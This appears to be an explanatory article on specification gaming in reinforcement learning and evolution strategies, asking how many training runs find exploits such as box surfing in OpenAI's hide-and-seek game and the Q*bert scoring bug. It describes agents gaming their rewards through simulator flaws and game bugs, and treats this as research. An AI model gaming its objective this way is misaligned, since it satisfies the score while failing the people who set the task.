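# Exploits that only some training runs find: evolutionary algorithms and deep reinforcement learning

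## What does it mean that only some runs find an exploit?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns a task by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. Evolutionary methods train programs for many of the same tasks by copying the best scorers with small random changes. Both sometimes produce a program that scores well in a way its designers never intended, for instance by using a bug in a video game. Both also depend on random numbers, so a researcher who trains the same system twice may get one program that uses the bug and another that plays normally.

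Specification gaming is behaviour that meets the literal wording of an objective but misses the outcome the designer wanted (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, *Specification gaming*, 2020). In one of the paper's examples, researchers wanted a robot arm to put a red block on top of a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. In another, a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which was possible only because of a flaw in the simulated physics. An exploit is the specific strategy that scores well in such a case by using a bug, a simulator flaw or a gap in the scoring rule.

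Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a poorer one misses. Luck can produce the same difference between runs of a single algorithm, but a researcher who trains it only once cannot see this.

### Where chance enters training

An agent is the program that acts, and its policy is the rule it uses to choose each action from what it observes. After every action, the environment returns a reward, a number that indicates how good or bad the current situation is. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to reinforcement learning, describes the agent's goal as maximising the return, which is the total reward over an episode, or one attempt at the task. In Atari video games, a standard test for these methods, an episode is one game and the return is the score. In *deep* reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network whose behaviour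 depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters.

During training, the agent plays, the algorithm changes the parameters to make well-rewarded actions more likely, and the agent plays again with the new policy. The agent isn't told which actions are good, so it has to find them by trial and error. The *Introduction* to Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning treats this search as one of the field's two distinguishing features, along with delayed rewards. Under this kind of search, a loophole that takes a precise series of odd moves earns no reward until the agent happens to make them, and training can't reinforce what the agent has never done. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained agents at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world. They describe learning to use tools there as a difficult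 search because only a very specific set of actions raises the reward.

Evolutionary methods don't adjust a policy while it plays. They let many fixed policies play, keep the ones that earned the most, add random variations and repeat. An evolution strategy is a version of this that keeps one current policy and improves it by adding random noise to its parameters many times and moving towards the versions that score best. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, used a very simple one to play Atari games, with a network of about 1.7 million parameters. In each round their program made 798 noisy copies of the current parameters, let each copy play one game, sorted the copies by score and combined the noise of the best 50:

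$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \sigma \sum_{j=1}^{50} w_j \, \epsilon_j$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the current list of parameters, $\epsilon_j$ is the noise that produced the copy ranked $j$, $\sigma$ sets how large the noise is, and the weights $w_j$ are larger for better copies. If no copy in any round triggers a bug, the updates don't steer the policy towards it. If one copy does, and the bug gives a high enough score, that copy ranks first and its noise gets the largest weight. Chrabaszcz and colleagues consider it an advantage of the method that different training runs can converge to qualitatively different solutions.

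A run is one complete training of a system. Its random choices come from a number generator that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, compare the seed's effect to nature and nurture because it changes both the network's starting parameters and the experience the agent then has. Small differences grow because the agent's early actions determine what data it learns from next. In *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), runs with every source of randomness fixed gave identical learning curves, but networks that shared their starting parameters and explored differently had different experiences almost from the first moves.

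Training runs that differ only in their random seed can give very different results. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) trained one algorithm ten times on a simulated running robot, changing only the seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016). In *Why2Speak* (2026), three seeds of the same training objective gave +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 for the same measured effect, so anyone who had trained only the second would have reported the opposite sign.

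### Three counts that reports confuse

Run frequency is the fraction of otherwise identical runs that find a given exploit within the training budget (the amount of training after which researchers stop a run). Discovery time is when in training a particular run finds the exploit. Episode frequency is the fraction of test games in which one trained policy uses it. Publications can describe any of the three as "how often" the exploit occurs, but none of them determines the others.

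Suppose someone trains ten policies, tests each on 100 games, and sees the exploit in 300 of the 1,000 games. This pooled rate of 30% could come from three policies that use the exploit in every game and seven that never do, which is a run frequency of 30%. It could also come from all ten policies using it in 30 games each, which is a run frequency of 100%.

Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) ran this kind of test on Atari scores in *Let's Play Again*, with ten seeds and 100 games per trained policy, and found both patterns. With one algorithm on Q\*bert, the scores of individual policies fell into two clusters, so the same policy did well in some games and badly in others. The mean, about 2,425 points, was among the least common scores. On Space Invaders, the two clusters appeared only in the pooled scores of all the policies. No exploit was involved, but a high-scoring exploit would produce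 the same two clusters, and a pooled histogram doesn't show whether they come from variation within each policy or from differences between policies.

The terminology adds to the confusion. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write of "training runs" but also of "evaluation runs", which are test games. They report that 22 of 30 evaluation runs of a policy that had learned to use a scoring bug in Q\*bert ended with a low score. This describes a single trained network that exploited the bug in around 8 of 30 games, but a reader could easily mistake the figure for the share of training runs that found the bug. "Trial" is also ambiguous, since Clary and colleagues use it in one place for a training run with its own seed and in another for a test game.

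Test games also take much less computation than training, so Clary and colleagues recommend running more of them. This helps show how one policy behaves, but a thousand extra games with that policy still give evidence from only one training run. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), a study of robot arms that learn from human demonstrations, first measures how much one trained policy's score changes on re-testing, then checks whether policies from different seeds differ by more than that.

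Readers can also mistake a discovery time for evidence of how many runs found an exploit. Baker and colleagues report that after 380 million episodes the seekers in their hide-and-seek game learned to ride on top of boxes ("box surfing"). That sentence gives the time of discovery but not the number of training runs that learned to box surf, which a reader has to look for elsewhere in the paper.

In a contest between two teams, a strategy can appear, stop working once the opponents adapt, and fade. A researcher who inspects only the final policies would miss it, so measuring how often runs find an exploit also requires a rule for whether to count strategies the agent later abandoned.

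### Runs that stopped too early, and runs that are not repeats

When a run doesn't find an exploit, it has only failed to find it within its training budget. Baker and colleagues tried a variant of their hide-and-seek game in which hiders had to protect food, hoping they would build large forts. Instead, the hiders pushed the seekers, who could not yet move, into a corner and walled them in with boxes. This took about 70 billion samples of training in the standard version (a sample is roughly one step of experience). It took about 35 billion without a penalty for hiders who stood near the walls, and about 140 billion with the penalty in force for the whole game. With a budget of 50 billion samples, they would have found the trick only in the version without the penalty.

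The training budget matters just as much for identical runs. Chrabaszcz and colleagues scored their runs at two points, labeled "1 hour" and "5 hours" of training, and the policies from their simple evolution strategy had improved significantly by the later point in 16 of 24 comparisons. They report that, at the 5-hour mark, the method exploits the design of some games and a bug in one. A flat learning curve is weak evidence that a run won't find an exploit later, because they also saw runs stay on a plateau for long periods. A count of runs that found an exploit should therefore include the budget, as in "none of three runs after N episodes".

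Counting also requires that every run use the same algorithm with the same settings (its hyperparameters, such as the size of each learning step). Patterson and colleagues compare an algorithm with fixed settings to a subspecies of laboratory rat, and each run to an individual rat. If the experimenter changes a setting, the next run belongs to a different subspecies, so its behaviour is not evidence about how much individuals of the first one vary.

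Papers often contain many more runs than replicates, so adding up all the runs can give a misleading frequency. Baker and colleagues list seven levels of randomness in their game world, and all six stages of strategy, including box surfing, emerged in three of them. The settings with fewer stages were the ones without walls, so the environment probably explains most of the difference and the seed little, and three in seven is not a run frequency. Similarly, Chrabaszcz and colleagues tested six sizes for the group of best copies with three runs each, so their 18 runs per game are six groups of three.

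### What three runs can establish

Papers often report three runs, so it is useful to know what we can infer from how many of the three find an exploit. Baker and colleagues plotted three seeds for their main result, Chrabaszcz and colleagues made three runs per game and method, and *Why2Speak* used three per objective in 2026.

Let $p$ be the true run frequency. If the runs are independent, all three miss the exploit with probability $(1-p)^3$. The exact 95% binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval contains every value of $p$ that gives at least a 2.5% chance of a count as low as the one observed or lower, and at least a 2.5% chance of a count as high or higher. If none of the three runs finds the exploit, the upper end of the interval is about 71%, where $(1-p)^3$ equals 2.5%. The intervals for the other counts are calculated in the same way.

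| Runs that found the exploit | Run frequencies compatible with the count |
|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 0% to about 71% |
| 1 of 3 | about 1% to 91% |
| 2 of 3 | about 9% to 99% |
| 3 of 3 | about 29% to 100% |

These ranges are very wide. Finding an exploit in one of three runs rules out almost nothing, so it could be a rare accident or something that nine runs in ten would find. Finding it in all three does rule out a rare accident, but it doesn't show that every run would find it, since an exploit that half of all runs find has a one in eight chance of appearing in all three.

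A count of zero is probably the easiest to misread, because it looks like evidence that there is no exploit. If 10% of runs find an exploit, three runs will all miss it with probability $0.9^3$, or about 73%. A team that trains only three times would therefore usually miss the exploit, and might wrongly conclude that its environment has no loophole of this kind.

Patterson and colleagues ran into the same problem with a rare failure. They trained DQN, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm, on a small test task called PuddleWorld, where about 5% of runs performed very badly. A sample of ten runs misses an outcome that rare about 60% of the time, and the sample in their example missed it. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) estimated each distribution of results from 250 runs, and on one simple task at least one run reached a return so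 unusual that the plotted curve doesn't show it.

All of this assumes that nobody chose the runs after seeing what they did. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* notes that it was not uncommon for researchers to report the best few runs out of several. Runs with exploits can be selected in the same way, since people often describe a run only because its strategy was strange. If a team trains thirty times and writes up three runs, one of which found the exploit, the reported rate is 1 of 3, and the interval in the table does not apply to it.

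## How many hide-and-seek runs discovered box surfing?

Baker and colleagues trained three runs for their main hide-and-seek result and reported that the seekers learned to surf on boxes, but not in how many of the three runs this happened. Other experiments in the same paper show that surfing occurred in more than one run, but the published accounts do not give its frequency across runs.

### The game

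Baker and colleagues built the game in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Each episode has one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine movable boxes, two movable ramps, and a random layout of fixed walls and rooms. An episode lasts 240 time steps. The seekers can't move during the first 96 steps, called the preparation phase, so the hiders have time to run away or rearrange the objects.

An agent moves by applying a force to itself and can also turn. It can grab the nearest object, which stays attached until the agent lets go, and it can lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. Agents receive the position, speed and size of things they can see within a 135-degree cone in front of them, and 30 range sensors measure the distance to whatever surrounds them.

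After the preparation phase, each hider receives +1 if all the hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them, and each seeker receives the opposite. Agents that stray too far outside the play area, an 18-metre square, receive −10. Agents receive no reward for touching a box, climbing a ramp or building anything.

Both teams learn by playing each other, a method called self-play. All the agents share one set of network parameters, but each acts on its own observations and memory. Because the opponents improve along with the learner, they are always about the right strength to learn from. A trick that wins for one team lowers the other team's reward, so training then favours behaviour that counters the trick. Baker and colleagues call the resulting sequence of new problems an "autocurriculum".

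Self-play also affects how to count surfing. The seekers have little reason to look for a new way into a shelter until the hiders have blocked the old one, so the chance that a run reaches surfing is roughly a product:

$$p_{\text{surf}} = p_{\text{defence}} \times p_{\text{surf given defence}}$$

Here $p_{\text{defence}}$ is the fraction of runs in which the hiders learn to put the ramps out of use, and the second factor is the fraction of those runs in which the seekers then learn to surf. A run that never reaches ramp defence lowers the overall fraction of runs that discover surfing, but it is not evidence about how hard surfing is to find once the ramps are out of use.

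### Six stages

Baker and colleagues describe six stages of strategy. The episode counts below are theirs, except the last, which comes from *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, a Quanta Magazine article based partly on interviews with the researchers.

| Stage | What the agents learn | Episodes of training so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Running and chasing | Hiders run away and seekers chase them | From the start |
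| 2. Fort building | Hiders move boxes together or against walls and lock them | About 25 million |
| 3. Ramp use | Seekers push a ramp to the shelter and jump in | About 100 million |
| 4. Ramp defence | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them | About 110 million |
| 5. Box surfing | Seekers ride a box to the shelter | About 380 million |
| 6. Surf defence | Hiders lock all the boxes before building | About 458 million |

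The first four stages took about 110 million episodes, and box surfing appeared about 270 million episodes later. The researchers had expected ramp defence to be the last stage, because locking the ramps far away seemed to deprive the seekers of their only tool. Given that belief, they could reasonably have stopped at 200 million episodes and published a four-stage result without box surfing.

### Why an agent can ride a box

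To surf, a seeker drags an unlocked box to the edge of the play area, next to a ramp that the hiders have locked there. The ramp can't be moved, but the seeker can still climb it to get onto the box, which is too high to climb otherwise. Standing on top, it grabs the box, which binds the two together. The seeker then applies its ordinary movement force, and both slide across the floor to the shelter.

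Box surfing would not work for a person. Someone who stands on a crate and pushes forwards with their feet pushes the crate backwards with equal force, so no net force moves the pair. In the simulation, the movement force acts on the agent from outside, whether or not the agent is touching the ground. If the agent has mass $m$, the box has mass $M$, the movement force is $F$ and the friction from the floor is $f$, the pair accelerates at roughly $(F-f)/(m+M)$. The simulator calculates this motion correctly, but a real agent could not produce the force.

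The designers had allowed for climbing and for dragging boxes, and box surfing came from doing both at once. OpenAI wrote in its blog post that it had not known the environment supported some of the six strategies. Bowen Baker told Quanta Magazine that the team was "definitely surprised" by box surfing. According to the same article, the first four stages had not surprised the team, and after ramp defence they suspected that the program would produce no new strategies.

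### One, two or three out of three

The evidence about individual runs is in two figures. One plots the teams' reward over training, with the six stages marked, and the other plots statistics about how the agents move and lock objects. Both show the average of three independent training runs as a solid line and each run as a dotted line. The accompanying text describes a single history, in which "the seekers learn" to surf at about 380 million episodes. It doesn't specify whether this is when the first run discovered surfing, a typical time, or when the average curve changes, and it doesn't give the number of runs that reached stage five or six.

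Elsewhere in the paper, Baker and colleagues write that agents go through "as many as six" distinct strategies. This gives only the maximum, so it would be true if three runs all reached stage six or if one did and two stopped earlier.

The blog post and Quanta Magazine don't give the number of runs that discovered box surfing either. The blog post describes the stages in the same way as the paper, and Quanta puts the start of surfing at almost 390 million games, close to the paper's figure. The count for the main experiment could therefore be one, two or three out of three. Even if it were known, three runs are too few to reliably estimate how often training leads to surfing.

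At least four runs must have discovered box surfing, because all six stages emerged in each of four set-ups. Three set-ups used different levels of randomness. In the fourth, the researchers gave each agent its own parameters instead of one shared set, and training needed more experience to reach the stages. We can't calculate how often runs discovered surfing without knowing how many failed to find it.

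The plots may also end too early to show surfing, or the defence against it, in slower runs. They stop at 500 million episodes, about 120 million after the reported time of discovery. In their tests of scale, Baker and colleagues report that the default model needed 132.3 million episodes to reach ramp defence, about 20% more than the roughly 110 million in their description of the stages. A run that was 20% slower throughout would start surfing at about 457 million episodes and learn the defence at about 550 million, after the plot ends. A count based on the curves would include that run in stage five but not stage six, and would miss surfing altogether in a run that was a third slower.

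### Detecting surfing in a training curve

Reward curves are not a reliable way to count the runs that discovered surfing, because, as Baker and colleagues note in a footnote, a new skill does not necessarily show up as a change in a team's reward. For example, the hiders' reward keeps falling even after they have learned to defend against surfing by locking the boxes, probably because teams of one or two hiders often don't have time to lock them all.

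Self-play makes this problem worse than it would be in an Atari game, where a scoring bug adds points against a fixed opponent. In hide-and-seek, one team's gain is the other team's loss. If the seekers learn to surf while the hiders get better at building, the two improvements can cancel out, and the curve stays flat even though both teams have changed. The curve can also move for reasons unrelated to surfing, such as when the seekers get faster at an old strategy. OpenAI's post similarly notes that skill ratings such as Elo, which compare a policy with earlier versions of itself, can show that the policy has improved but not whether it found a new strategy or got better at an old one.

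The researchers therefore also recorded two things for boxes and for ramps: the largest distance that any one moved during a game, and the number locked at the end. They recorded both separately for the preparation phase. Fort building appears as more moving and locking of boxes during preparation, and ramp use as more ramp movement once the seekers are free. Surf defence appears as more boxes locked during preparation. This statistic also shows cooperation between hiders, since teams of two and three locked 25% and 36% more boxes than a single hider.

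Surfing leaves only a weak trace in the statistics. Baker and colleagues describe it as a slight increase in box movement during the main phase of the game. If the average over three runs rises by one metre, all three runs might have risen by one metre, or one might have risen by three metres while the other two did not change, so the average does not show how many runs discovered surfing. The dotted lines for individual seeds are more useful, but they still plot box movement, not surfing. Seekers that drag boxes for other reasons would also raise the curve, and a run in which seekers surf in only a few games might barely change it.

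OpenAI acknowledges in its post that a statistic for absolute movement does not show which direction the agents moved. In comparison experiments, OpenAI also trained agents without any opponent, rewarding them for reaching situations they had seldom been in before. These agents moved objects too, but in a seemingly undirected way. Object movement can therefore suggest that something has changed in a run, but someone has to watch the games to find out what.

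Box surfing could have been measured directly, because the simulator tracks the position of every agent and box at every step. A short script could flag each step on which a seeker is above a box, holding it, and moving with it. Applied to games saved at regular intervals from each seed, the script would give the run frequency, the discovery time in each run, and the episode frequency. It would also show whether seekers stop surfing once the hiders learn to lock the boxes. Baker and colleagues don't plot such a measure. They were studying whether competition produces a long sequence of strategies, which only requires showing that the sequence can occur.

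### What changed the number of stages

Baker and colleagues call the sequence of strategies "fairly robust", as long as the environment is randomised during training. The experiments behind this claim compare different set-ups, and agents in several of them stopped well short of surfing, so the results do not show that nearly every run goes through all six stages.

Fewer stages emerged with less randomisation. Across the seven levels of randomness, the number ranged from all six stages down to two. Sometimes a simpler strategy replaced the missing stages, such as hiders running away while holding boxes as moving shields. The table of these results gives the number of stages for each level but not the number of runs, so it does not show whether surfing is impossible at a level with four stages, or only slow or unlikely and the researchers' runs happened not to find it.

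Batch size, the amount of data used for each update, also mattered. Baker and colleagues measure it in chunks of ten consecutive steps, with a default of 64,000 chunks. Between 32,000 and 128,000, larger batches reached ramp defence in much less wall-clock time but in about the same number of episodes. With batches of 8,000 and 16,000, according to OpenAI, training never reached ramp defence within the allotted number of episodes. This doesn't establish that small batches prevent surfing, because the experiment measured only the time to stage four. In terms of the product above, $p_{\text{defence}}$ was low for small batches at this budget, but the second factor was not measured. It is therefore also unknown whether batches of 32,000 and 128,000 would produce surfing as often as the default.

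A third change was to the value function, a second network that estimates how much reward an agent can expect from the current situation. Training uses this estimate to judge whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. By default, the value function receives the complete state of the game during training, including objects and agents hidden from the acting agent, while the policy receives only what its agent can observe. When Baker and colleagues restricted the value function to the agent's own observations, training got no further than stage three, ramp use. A plausible explanation is that much of what decides the game, such as a seeker approaching from behind a wall, is hidden from the agent, which makes the estimate a noisier guide to which actions helped.

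The researchers also found that smaller design decisions, such as the minimum number of elongated boxes and whether locks belong to the whole team or to individual agents, could drastically increase the amount of experience training needed. With a fixed training budget, a large enough increase would reduce the number of runs that find an exploit as much as making the exploit impossible would.

So "fairly robust" holds for a particular range of set-ups, those with varied environments, large batches, a value function with full information, and suitable rules for boxes and locks. Surfing emerged in more than one of these set-ups, which is evidence that it did not depend on one lucky configuration. These results don't measure robustness to the seed, which would require many runs of one fixed set-up.

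### The other exploits, and how later accounts tell them

Box surfing was one of several unintended behaviours in the project. Packt Hub, a technology news site, lists three others from OpenAI's blog post. Without a penalty for leaving the play area, hiders learned "in rare cases" to take a box and run away with it endlessly. Hiders also learned to remove ramps from the game by exploiting how the simulator handles contact between objects. Seekers learned to launch themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. OpenAI wrote in its Twitter announcement, reproduced by The Sociable, that the agents were "ultimately using tools in the environment to break our simulated physics".

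The only indication of frequency in these descriptions is the phrase "in rare cases", which is ambiguous. It could mean that few training runs produced endless running, that hiders in a typical run did it in few games, or that it happened in only a few versions of the environment. How likely a new run is to do the same depends on which reading is correct.

Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) give a more recent account in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of stories about AI systems that surprised their developers. In their version, the early play area had no boundaries, and the hiders grabbed a wall and ran backwards with it forever, keeping it between themselves and the seekers. The hiders would "always win" until the researchers enclosed the space and added the penalty for leaving it. The ramps disappeared, according to the same account, when hiders pushed a ramp into a corner at just the right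 angle and it went through the wall.

This account makes endless running sound like the normal outcome in the early environment, while the blog post describes it as rare. Both could be true if few runs discovered the strategy but hiders won every game in those runs. The difference might also come from retelling, since the hiders carry a box in one version and a wall in the other. Dharna and colleagues don't give the number of runs for any of the hide-and-seek exploits. They list their sources as OpenAI's blog post and Jeff Clune, an editor of the collection whom OpenAI had thanked for feedback on its 2019 post and paper. Their statement that the agents "repeatedly" found new exploits refers to a series of different exploits, not to several runs finding the same one.

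They also describe surfing as a bug in the physics simulator, but they quote a more specific explanation from OpenAI, that agents move by a force that works even in the air. Surfing follows from this choice about how agents move, whereas pushing a ramp through a solid wall exploits a flaw in the simulated contact between objects. If a designer had allowed the force only on the ground, surfing would have disappeared without any repair to MuJoCo.

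After the researchers added a penalty for leaving the play area, agents had far less reason to run away endlessly, so runs from before and after the change can't be added together. The three main runs come from the final environment, in which the team had already closed some loopholes but left surfing possible. The paper does not include the number of runs trained in earlier versions or how many of them showed each exploit.

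### Later versions of the game

Independent repetitions could show how many runs discover box surfing if they kept the game the same, but some later studies used a simpler version. This "quadrant" environment, which Baker and colleagues also describe, has a single room in one corner of the play area. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) uses it with two hiders, one seeker, one box and one ramp. The hiders and objects start inside the room, and the seeker starts outside. An episode lasts 80 steps, and every agent can observe the full state of the game.

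The quadrant environment has four stages, and surfing is not among them, probably because the seeker has no box to ride. In the second stage, the hiders block the door with the only box and lock it there, and the seeker can't unlock it. Even a hundred quadrant runs without surfing would therefore not lower the fraction of full-game runs that discovered it, because they don't test the same thing.

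*Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem* (2023) keeps the 40% preparation phase but changes the episode length and the seekers' task. Its episodes last 3,072 steps, with a decision every third step, so agents make about 1,024 decisions per game compared with 240 in the original. Its seekers hunt and tag the hiders, whereas the original rewards seekers just for seeing them. A seeker can earn reward in the original by looking over a wall from the top of a box, but this would be less useful in a game of tag. Despite the title, runs of this game are therefore not additional samples from the same distribution as OpenAI's three runs.

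*AgentGarten* (2026) is a very different version of the game, with one hider against one seeker. Both are pretrained agents that act by writing short Python programs and see the world through images generated by a neural network. They start with no notes on strategy but carry notes from one round to the next. The paper presents one recorded run of several rounds, each with five games, and reports that the agents learned and refined multi-step ways of using objects. They had far less practice than the 25 million episodes that preceded the first forts in OpenAI's original experiment, but they had already learned a great deal before their first game and may have come across descriptions of that experiment's forts and ramps. The run shows that such agents can develop these strategies, but a single run can't establish what fraction of runs would.

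## How often did evolution strategies find the Q*bert scoring bug?

Evolution strategies found the Q\*bert bug in one of the three runs that Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained with their main settings. The trained policy from that run used the bug in 8 of 30 test games, which they report as 22 games with a low score. They don't state the one-in-three figure, but readers can work it out from the average test score they give for each run. These averages make the bug easier to count than box surfing.

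### The game and the algorithm

In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes. Landing on a cube changes its colour, and the player finishes a round by changing all of them while avoiding enemies, especially a snake called Coily. In the Atari 2600 version, a finished cube earns 25 points and luring Coily off the pyramid earns 500, according to Arcade History, a reference site for old games.

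Chrabaszcz and colleagues call their method the canonical evolution strategy, because it is a basic algorithm from the 1970s. In each round, 798 noisy copies of the network play one game each, always taking the action that the network rates highest, and the policy moves towards the best 50. The copy ranked $j$ gets the weight

$$w_j = \frac{\ln(50.5) - \ln(j)}{\sum_{k=1}^{50} \left(\ln(50.5) - \ln(k)\right)}$$

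This gives the best copy 8.2% of the total, the tenth 3.4% and the fiftieth 0.02%. Only the ranking matters, so a copy that scores a million points by triggering a bug gets the same 8.2% as one that beats the runner-up by 25 points.

So a single lucky game isn't enough for a run to learn the bug. With 1.7 million parameters, the noise in different copies points in almost unrelated directions, and each update moves the policy only about 8% of the way towards the best copy. The new policy may well not trigger the bug, so some of the next 798 copies have to trigger it again. The more of them that do, the more of the 50 places they fill, and a quarter of the copies would fill all 50.

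A run has many chances to hit a rare event. Chrabaszcz and colleagues' runs made up to thousands of updates each, and 1,000 updates take about 800,000 games. Suppose, for illustration, that a bug happens by accident in one game in a million. The probability that it happens at least once in 800,000 games is then $1-(1-10^{-6})^{800{,}000}$, or about 55%. The bug would never occur in about half of the runs, and in some of the others it would occur and then be lost.

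The paper's main purpose was to compare this simple method with a more elaborate one from OpenAI. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) had reported in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* that it achieved competitive results on most Atari games after an hour of training. OpenAI's method adds each noise pattern to the parameters of one copy and subtracts it from those of another. It also uses the ranks of all the copies instead of only the best 50, so the top copy carries about 0.25% of the total weight. In theory, that makes it less likely to be misled by a single fluke game. OpenAI had not released its Atari code, so Chrabaszcz and colleagues wrote their own version with help from an OpenAI researcher.

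### The experiment

They chose eight Atari games: Alien, BeamRider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q\*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Each method got three training runs per game, and each run used 400 processors for ten hours. The final results are labelled "5 hours" because the same work would take that long on 800 processors. The "1 hour" results come from a policy they saved after two hours, or after a billion frames of play if that came sooner.

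Each saved policy then played 30 test games. Each game begins with a random number of idle actions, up to 30, so that the policy doesn't always face the same start. It ends when the agent has lost all its lives or made 25,000 decisions. The agent decides once every four frames, so 25,000 decisions take about 28 minutes at the console's 60 frames per second. If a bug keeps giving points until the game ends, this cap limits the score.

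### Two odd ways to score

In one of the strategies that Chrabaszcz and colleagues describe, the agent scores some points and then stops trying to finish the round. It waits until Coily is right beside it and jumps off the pyramid, and Coily jumps after it. In their preprint, they explain that the agent loses a life but earns enough points from Coily's death to win a new one, so it can repeat the cycle. They correct this in the version published in the proceedings of a 2018 conference, where they say that the game has a known bug and doesn't count the jump as a lost life. Atari Compendium, an online catalogue of tricks and bugs, describes the same trick on the right-hand side of the pyramid, whereas the evolved agent jumped off the left. According to the catalogue, a player can use the trick to score more than 100,000 points without leaving the first round.

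The training set-up probably made this trick more attractive. Many deep reinforcement learning systems clip rewards, limiting each one to a small fixed range, so luring Coily would be worth no more than colouring a cube. Chrabaszcz and colleagues left rewards at their full size, which made luring Coily worth as much as colouring twenty cubes. They note that their agents focused more on high-reward behaviour, sometimes at the expense of the game's main objective.

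In the other, better-known strategy, the agent finishes the first round and then jumps from platform to platform, apparently at random. The platforms blink and the score climbs to nearly a million before the time limit, but the game doesn't move on to the next round. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not know why this happened.

The published paper reports that the bug also works on an original Atari console, though some players suspected a fault in the emulator, the program that imitates the console on a modern computer. Timing seems to be critical on the console. According to Atari Compendium, a player who repeats the agent's exact moves on a real cartridge gets a red Coily, and the round ends normally, unless the player pauses slightly before the first jump after completing the round.

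Human players had already found the jump with Coily, and may have found the blinking platforms too, although BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game* reported a belief that no human player had ever uncovered the agent's tricks. In an AtariAge forum thread that mckafka99 (2018) started, a player called FujiSkunk recognised the glitch and wrote that it had happened often enough over the years to be an obvious bug, though never on demand. Another player in the thread had played the game heavily and never seen it. These are memories from long after the event, but they suggest that people, like training runs, differ in whether they come across the glitch.

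The BBC also asked Warren Davis, who had worked on the original arcade game. He thought the behaviour "certainly doesn't look right" but doubted that the arcade version would do the same. He didn't know the code of the home version, which the games database Pixelated Arcade credits to Dave Hampton.

The most detailed explanation of the bug comes from ChildOfCv, who posted in 2020 in an AtariAge thread started by LS650 (2018). The game stores the countdown for the end-of-round bonus in memory directly after a list of horizontal positions for the rows of the pyramid. Because of another bug, Coily sometimes moves two squares at once. If he does so at the end of a round, when Q\*bert is on the bottom row and Coily is just above him, Coily may land in a row that doesn't exist. The game would then keep writing Coily's position over the countdown, which would never reach zero, so the round would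 never end. ChildOfCv had not tested this theory. If it is right, the bug needs both characters in particular places at a particular moment, which would help explain why it doesn't appear in most games.

### Working out which run found the bug

These are the Q\*bert results for the canonical strategy and the reimplemented OpenAI strategy. Each cell gives one run's mean score over 30 test games, followed by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread around the mean.

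| Method and training time | Lowest run | Middle run | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical, "1 hour" | 5,850 ± 0 | 6,625 ± 0 | 8,000 ± 0 |
| Canonical, "5 hours" | 5,137 ± 4,094 | 16,673 ± 6 | 263,242 ± 433,050 |
| OpenAI strategy, "1 hour" | 1,250 ± 0 | 1,400 ± 0 | 8,275 ± 0 |
| OpenAI strategy, "5 hours" | 4,300 ± 0 | 5,075 ± 0 | 12,775 ± 0 |

Chrabaszcz and colleagues sorted the runs by score separately for each training time, so the highest-scoring run after one hour may not be the highest-scoring after five. They also don't say which run found the bug. The highest-scoring canonical run is the most likely candidate, because the standard deviation of its scores is larger than their mean, which can happen only if a few games scored far more than the rest.

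Suppose that 8 of its 30 games used the bug and scored $H$ points each, and that the other 22 scored $L$. The mean and standard deviation are then

$$\frac{8H + 22L}{30} = 263{,}242 \qquad\text{and}\qquad (H-L)\,\frac{\sqrt{8 \times 22}}{30} = 433{,}050$$

The second equation gives a gap of about 979,000 points between games with the bug and games without it. Putting that into the first equation gives roughly 981,000 points with the bug and 2,100 without. If the standard deviation was calculated by dividing by 29 instead of 30, the scores are about 969,000 and 6,500. Either way, the higher score fits the preprint's description of the bug as worth "close to 1 million" points. The lower score is only a rough estimate, because changing $H$ by 10,000 shifts it by about 3,600.

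Other splits fit worse. With seven high-scoring games, each would need over a million points, and the games that the preprint calls low would need about 24,000. With nine, the low scores would have to be negative. So if the games fall into two tight groups, the averages alone suggest that eight games had the bug. The preprint separately reports 22 low scores out of 30, which also leaves eight.

The link between this row and the run with the bug is still an inference. The remark about 22 low scores could in principle describe a policy from another experiment, but then the row's close fit would be a remarkable coincidence.

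The spreads also rule out the other two canonical runs, neither of which could have had a test game anywhere near a million points. Among 30 numbers, none can lie more than $\sqrt{29}$, or about 5.4, standard deviations above the mean, because a score that far out would also raise the standard deviation. No test game in the lowest run could therefore have scored above about 27,200 points. The middle run's scores barely varied. Scores in these results come in steps of 25, and 28 games at 16,675 plus two at 16,650 give exactly the printed mean of 16,673.3 and spread of 6.2.

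Evolution strategies found the bug in one of three runs, with an episode frequency of 8 in 30. With only three runs, the true share of runs that find it could be anywhere from about 1% to 91%.

It is less clear which run, if any, produced the jumps with Coily. The middle run's nearly identical scores are consistent with a fixed routine, but they are weak evidence because nine of the twelve results above have no spread at all. Its score of 16,675 also allows for at most 33 lures at 500 points each, or about one every 50 seconds in a full-length game. That seems slow for a trick that the agent can repeat indefinitely.

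### What the count depends on

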